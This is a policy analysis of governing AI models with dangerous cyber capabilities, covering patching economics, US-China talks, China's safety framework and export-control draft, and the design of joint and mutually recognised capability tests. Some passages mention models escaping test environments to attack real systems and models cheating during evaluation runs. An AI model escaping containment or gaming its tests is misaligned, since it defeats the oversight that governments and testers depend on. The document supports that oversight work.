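One objection to relying on adaptation is that defence costs more than attack, because the defender has to protect every way in and an attacker needs only one. UK AISI estimated that each run of the simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, an attacker could try 22 times for around $1,000, and a model that succeeds one time in ten would probably succeed at least once. By contrast, a hospital may have to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars to replace a single scanner.

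Defenders can share their work. Suppose a software maker spends $100,000 to find and repair a flaw in a program that 50,000 organisations use. That is $2 per organisation, and the repair also makes the flaw useless to every attacker who had found it. But if each organisation then spends $500 of staff time installing the fix, the total is $25 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that AI can make finding flaws much cheaper without reducing the cost of installing fixes, which is most of the total.

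A defender also does not have to close every way in. An attacker who gets past the first barrier still has to move through the network without being noticed, and backups reduce the damage if he succeeds. The $46 figure does not reflect the difficulty of avoiding detection, because UK AISI's simulated network had no active defenders.

A government should weigh the cost of a defence mainly against the damage it prevents, rather than against the cost of the attack. WannaCry cost the English health service an estimated £92 million, and the fix that would have stopped it was free for most of the affected computers. A few million pounds spent on staff to install it would have been good value, however little the attackers had spent.

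In biology the objection is harder to answer. Every vaccine dose and mask costs money, and a country has to buy enough for everyone without knowing whether anybody will attack. Better ventilation and disease monitoring are easier to justify because they also help against ordinary epidemics.

Cyber defence mainly lacks people and money to install fixes. In August 2026, OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies published an open letter calling for collective action (Washenko, *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*, 2026). In November, the White House announced a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Large companies and federal agencies can probably act on such plans, but a small hospital or water company may have one person looking after all its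 computers. Public money would do the most good in these smaller organisations, where it could pay for automatic updates, tested backups and the replacement of machines whose makers no longer repair them.

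## Action by the developer's own government and agreements between governments

Patches and backups limit what an attacker can do with a dangerous model, but only the developer's home government can reliably stop its release or compel a test beforehand, because the company is within its reach. Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Because Beijing allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that officials did not think the risk unacceptable.

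Moving abroad may not free a company from its home government's control. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The sale was reversed after Chinese authorities reviewed it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The US government used similar power at home in June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to take two models offline the same night.

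### What another government can ask for

A government without such power over a developer can ask the developer's home government to use its own. The requests below are listed from least to most demanding.

| Request | What the home government would do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning channel | Report serious AI incidents | The US and China agreed on one in September but published no details |
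| Shared results | Pass on test results, ideally before release | Some sharing between allies |
| Joint tests | Test the same model together | Several exercises among allied institutes, without China |
| Mutual recognition | Accept the other side's test instead of repeating it | None for dangerous capabilities |
| Agreed thresholds | Act when a model reaches a level set in advance | None between governments |
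| Verified limits | Let others check that its companies comply | None |

A warning channel demands little of a government, which still decides what to report, whereas an agreed threshold could oblige it to hold back a product from one of its own leading companies. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but the Paris summit in February 2025 produced none.

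Limits on training or in-house use are hard to verify because inspectors would need access to data centres. A promise not to publish certain weights is much easier to check, because anyone can see when weights are published, and a foreign institute can download them and test whether the model exceeds the agreed level. Governments might therefore be able to verify a limit on open releases long before they could verify one on training.

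### What China asks of its own developers

China's compulsory filing before public release covers services offered to the Chinese public and mainly concerns content. Its newer policies focus more on loss of control. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. China is also preparing a mandatory national standard for agent safety. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

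Two weeks later TC260, a Chinese standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Research institutes and companies helped write it under the regulator's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that models which improve themselves might develop faster than people can foresee or control. The framework's first priority is to promote AI innovation.

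The framework sorts risks into faults in the technology itself, misuse or failure in applications, and wider effects on society. It includes guidelines for developers and an appendix on managing agents. It also has a scale of five risk levels, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis. The framework is guidance, so it gives officials no new power to stop a release. But TC260 also wrote the standard that companies use for the compulsory filing, and its advice could become a practical requirement in the same way.

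The framework defines risk broadly. According to OhmyNews, one clause lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, because they interrupt supplies. An American official who proposes talks on "AI safety" may have hacking and pathogens in mind, but the Chinese side could reasonably reply that the talks also cover export controls on chips.

### The export draft of 16 October

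On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology" and require a licence for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the technology it would ban could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and core government systems (etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026)).

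The draft was still a proposal on 17 November, when Ding and Anderson reported on it. The public consultation had closed two days earlier, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. However, one part took effect immediately, requiring exporters of any listed technology to register the export beforehand until the final list comes into force. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions.

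For large models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it. No Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
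- It ranks in the world's top ten on a public evaluation of performance, specialised skills, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure.

These conditions apply to leading models, whether or not they are dangerous. For example, a model could need a licence because it ranked in the top ten for safety. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect Chinese intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities as mainly about state security.

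Whether the draft would stop anyone from publishing weights depends on how the ministry classifies the model. The table follows the spokesperson's statement.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves weights online that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new model on the restricted list | Automatic licence, so release with little delay |
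| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| Installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may apply |
| Lets foreigners use a hosted model through an app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Exports banned malicious-code technology | Forbidden |

The draft's effect depends on whether the ministry counts a general-purpose model such as Kimi K3, which can write both ordinary software and attack code, as malicious-code technology. If it does, the draft would be a stronger control on dangerous model weights than any American law. If the ban covers only specialised attack tools, the model would get an automatic licence. The ministry's stated support for open source suggests the narrower meaning, but this won't be settled until the final text is published or the rule is first applied.

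Even an automatic licence could be useful, since the ministry would learn about a release before it happened. Beijing could later ask for a test result on the same form, or move dangerous models to case-by-case review. In the short run, however, the draft may prompt companies to publish large models before the rule is final because, as ChinaTalk points out, the rule doesn't cover technology that is already public.

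### The US-China talks

The American and Chinese governments last held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, after President Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

At their Washington summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text refers to AI. The White House also expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text says "in November". The passages on AI don't mention testing, thresholds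 or published weights.

The White House did not say when the US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would count or what each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, consultant Paul Triolo says that each country first needs a domestic system that requires major companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The United States has state laws that require such reporting, but no federal law.

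An incident channel would also miss the most important case for testing, when a developer finds a danger before releasing a model. If a Chinese developer found that its next open-weight model could shut down a hospital network, there would be no incident to report yet. The two governments would need to agree to report bad test results from unreleased models too.

On 10 November, before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions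 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

Neither account, as reported, mentions an exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether one took place. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

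### Joint tests by allied institutes

Governments that trust each other more have made more progress. A network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member.

The network has run joint exercises to see whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same model. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its use of several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. A second exercise covered ten languages. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI models used to grade answers disagreed with human graders often enough that people had to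 check their grades.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents on leaking information, fraud and hacking. Results depended partly on settings such as the number of attempts and the randomness of the model's answers. Reading the full record of a run also revealed problems that were not visible in the final score. None of the three exercises dealt with biological weapons, where institutes would have to share far more sensitive questions. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came closer to an official test of dangerous capabilities, but it involved only two close allies.

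Chance alone can make institutes disagree. Suppose two of them apply the same rule, that a model fails if it completes an attack even once, and the model's true success rate is 10%. If a and b are the chances that each institute sees at least one success:

chance of opposite verdicts = a × (1 − b) + b × (1 − a)

| Attempts by one institute | Attempts by the other | Chance of opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
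| 10 | 10 | 45% |
| 5 | 29 | 58% |
| 29 | 29 | 9% |

If the two institutes each made ten attempts, their verdicts would conflict almost half the time, even if both did everything correctly. A developer could then cite whichever verdict it preferred. An agreement on joint testing should therefore set the number of attempts as well as the task.

### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the test. Developers would not need a separate test in every market, and small countries could rely on institutes with more staff.

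The EU and the US rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. They signed an agreement in 1998, but the part on medicines did not work in practice until a revised version took effect in November 2017. Before relying on European inspections, the US Food and Drug Administration assessed each member state's inspectorate, which it finished for human medicines only in July 2019. Each side can now normally use the other's inspection reports and send its own inspectors elsewhere. Each still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine, and can still inspect a factory if it has doubts.

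It took two close partners about 20 years to get there, with a shared idea of what a clean factory looks like. Testing for dangerous AI capabilities lacks several things that made it possible:

- **A fixed product.** A developer can change a hosted model without telling anyone, so last month's result may describe a different model. With published weights, testers can at least confirm from the hash that they have the same files.
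- **A standard amount of effort.** Institutes differ in the tools, computing power and further training they give a model.
- **Common scoring.** They would need the same rules for runs in which the model cheated, and for whether safeguards are on or off.
- **Approved testers.** No international body checks whether a laboratory is competent to run these tests.

Relying too readily on another country's regulator can be dangerous, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Regulators around the world had largely accepted the aircraft's American certification, even though the US regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the European regulator did its own review before letting it fly again. An agreement on AI tests should likewise let each country retest a model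 and quickly suspend its recognition of another country's results.

Countries could begin by accepting one another's test results while each government decides how to act on them. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the work follows agreed methods, but each country decides which chemicals to allow. For AI, two countries' testing institutes could agree that a model completed an attack in 12 of 29 attempts even if their governments disagreed about releasing the model.

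### Reasons to cooperate, and reasons for doubt

The US and Chinese governments each have cause to worry about the other country's models. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained about the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says one country could mistake an AI-enabled attack for deliberate escalation by the other. It also argues that neither country benefits if small groups gain biological capabilities that once required a state laboratory.

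Beijing may also come to restrict open releases for its own reasons. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will prompt this, because the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely. He finds a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible cause. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might conclude, as the US had, that some models were too dangerous to release. If so, foreign test results could be persuasive, since they might give Chinese officials information their own companies had not published.

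But neither government separates safety from its wish to win. Bessent says American companies' technological lead is the best defence against Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) thought Washington had sought the September talks because it feared falling behind. When an American official asks China to delay a free model that competes with American products, Chinese officials will suspect protectionism.

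The US could weaken that suspicion by holding its own open-weight developers to the same threshold. An institute in a country with no leading model could also run the test. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says UK AISI has the technical credibility for this sort of role, though Beijing might not regard a close American ally as neutral. Singapore might be easier for both sides to accept.

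Secrecy is harder to overcome, because a full report on a hacking test may contain working attacks and the US benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified. The two governments could still exchange a description of the task, the number of attempts and the success rate, which would be enough to prompt the other government to run its own test.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that senior officials and technical experts from both countries exchange technical practices. It would keep export controls and open-source policy off the agenda so that disputes over them do not end the talks. This is probably the most that the two governments could start soon. However, it would exclude the question of when a government should stop the publication of model weights, the issue on which other countries most need Beijing's cooperation.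 A sensible next step would be to discuss individual test results without first agreeing on a general policy for open models.

### Chips as leverage

The United States could offer chips in return for testing. Under its November rule, the Commerce Department could let overseas data centres exceed the limit of about 760 H100-class chips for Chinese customers only if models are independently tested before publication.

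In November 2025 the US approved large chip sales to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. This is a partial precedent, because those governments were eager for American technology and had no comparable chip industry of their own.

The amount of leverage depends on what the developer wants to train. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as assumed earlier, 760 chips would take this long:

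| Training run | FLOP | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Under 4 months |
| Largest Chinese runs by October 2026 | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 2 years |
| Threshold in the Chinese draft and in California | 10²⁶ | About 10 years |

A developer could train a model like Kimi K2 within the limit and would need nothing from Washington. The offer would be valuable for the largest training runs, unless the developer has enough chips in China. Renting out chips also gives more leverage than selling them, because a data centre operator can close an account if the developer breaks its promise, while a chip is hard to take back once it is in China.

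The offer may lose its value over time. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. More chips also help a developer build a more capable model, so the US would have to judge whether a tested model that arrives sooner is safer than an untested one that arrives later. For an open-weight model near a dangerous threshold, delaying the model may be more valuable than testing it.

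### A model from a country that joins nothing

Even if the US and China agreed to hold back the weights of certain models, a laboratory in a third country could still publish its own. It could, for example, take Kimi K3, whose weights are already public, train it further to improve its hacking skills, and release the result. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar objection to restrictions on American developers, saying that people elsewhere would still get comparable capabilities.

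The agreement would then give defenders about as much time as the third country's best laboratory needs to catch up. A year would be enough to repair most company servers in the earlier calculation, but a month would be almost no help. This is a reason to include the few countries that can train or substantially improve a frontier model, and to worry less about the rest.

The allied network should also offer countries some benefit for joining. Many smaller countries have no institute able to test a frontier model, so members could offer to test models for them and share the methods. China is competing for the same countries through its new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and its commerce ministry has promised members easier access to Chinese technology. Chatham House regards the organisation as a rival to American-led efforts, and finds that China and the United States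 are both more concerned with who gets AI models than with what the models do. A country could join both groups, and an agreed test method would be more useful if both could use it.

If the third country still refuses, other governments can use only the measures that apply to any developer beyond their reach, though the US may also be able to withhold chips for the laboratory's next model. A joint request from the US and China would probably be more effective, because few countries could easily do without both as suppliers.
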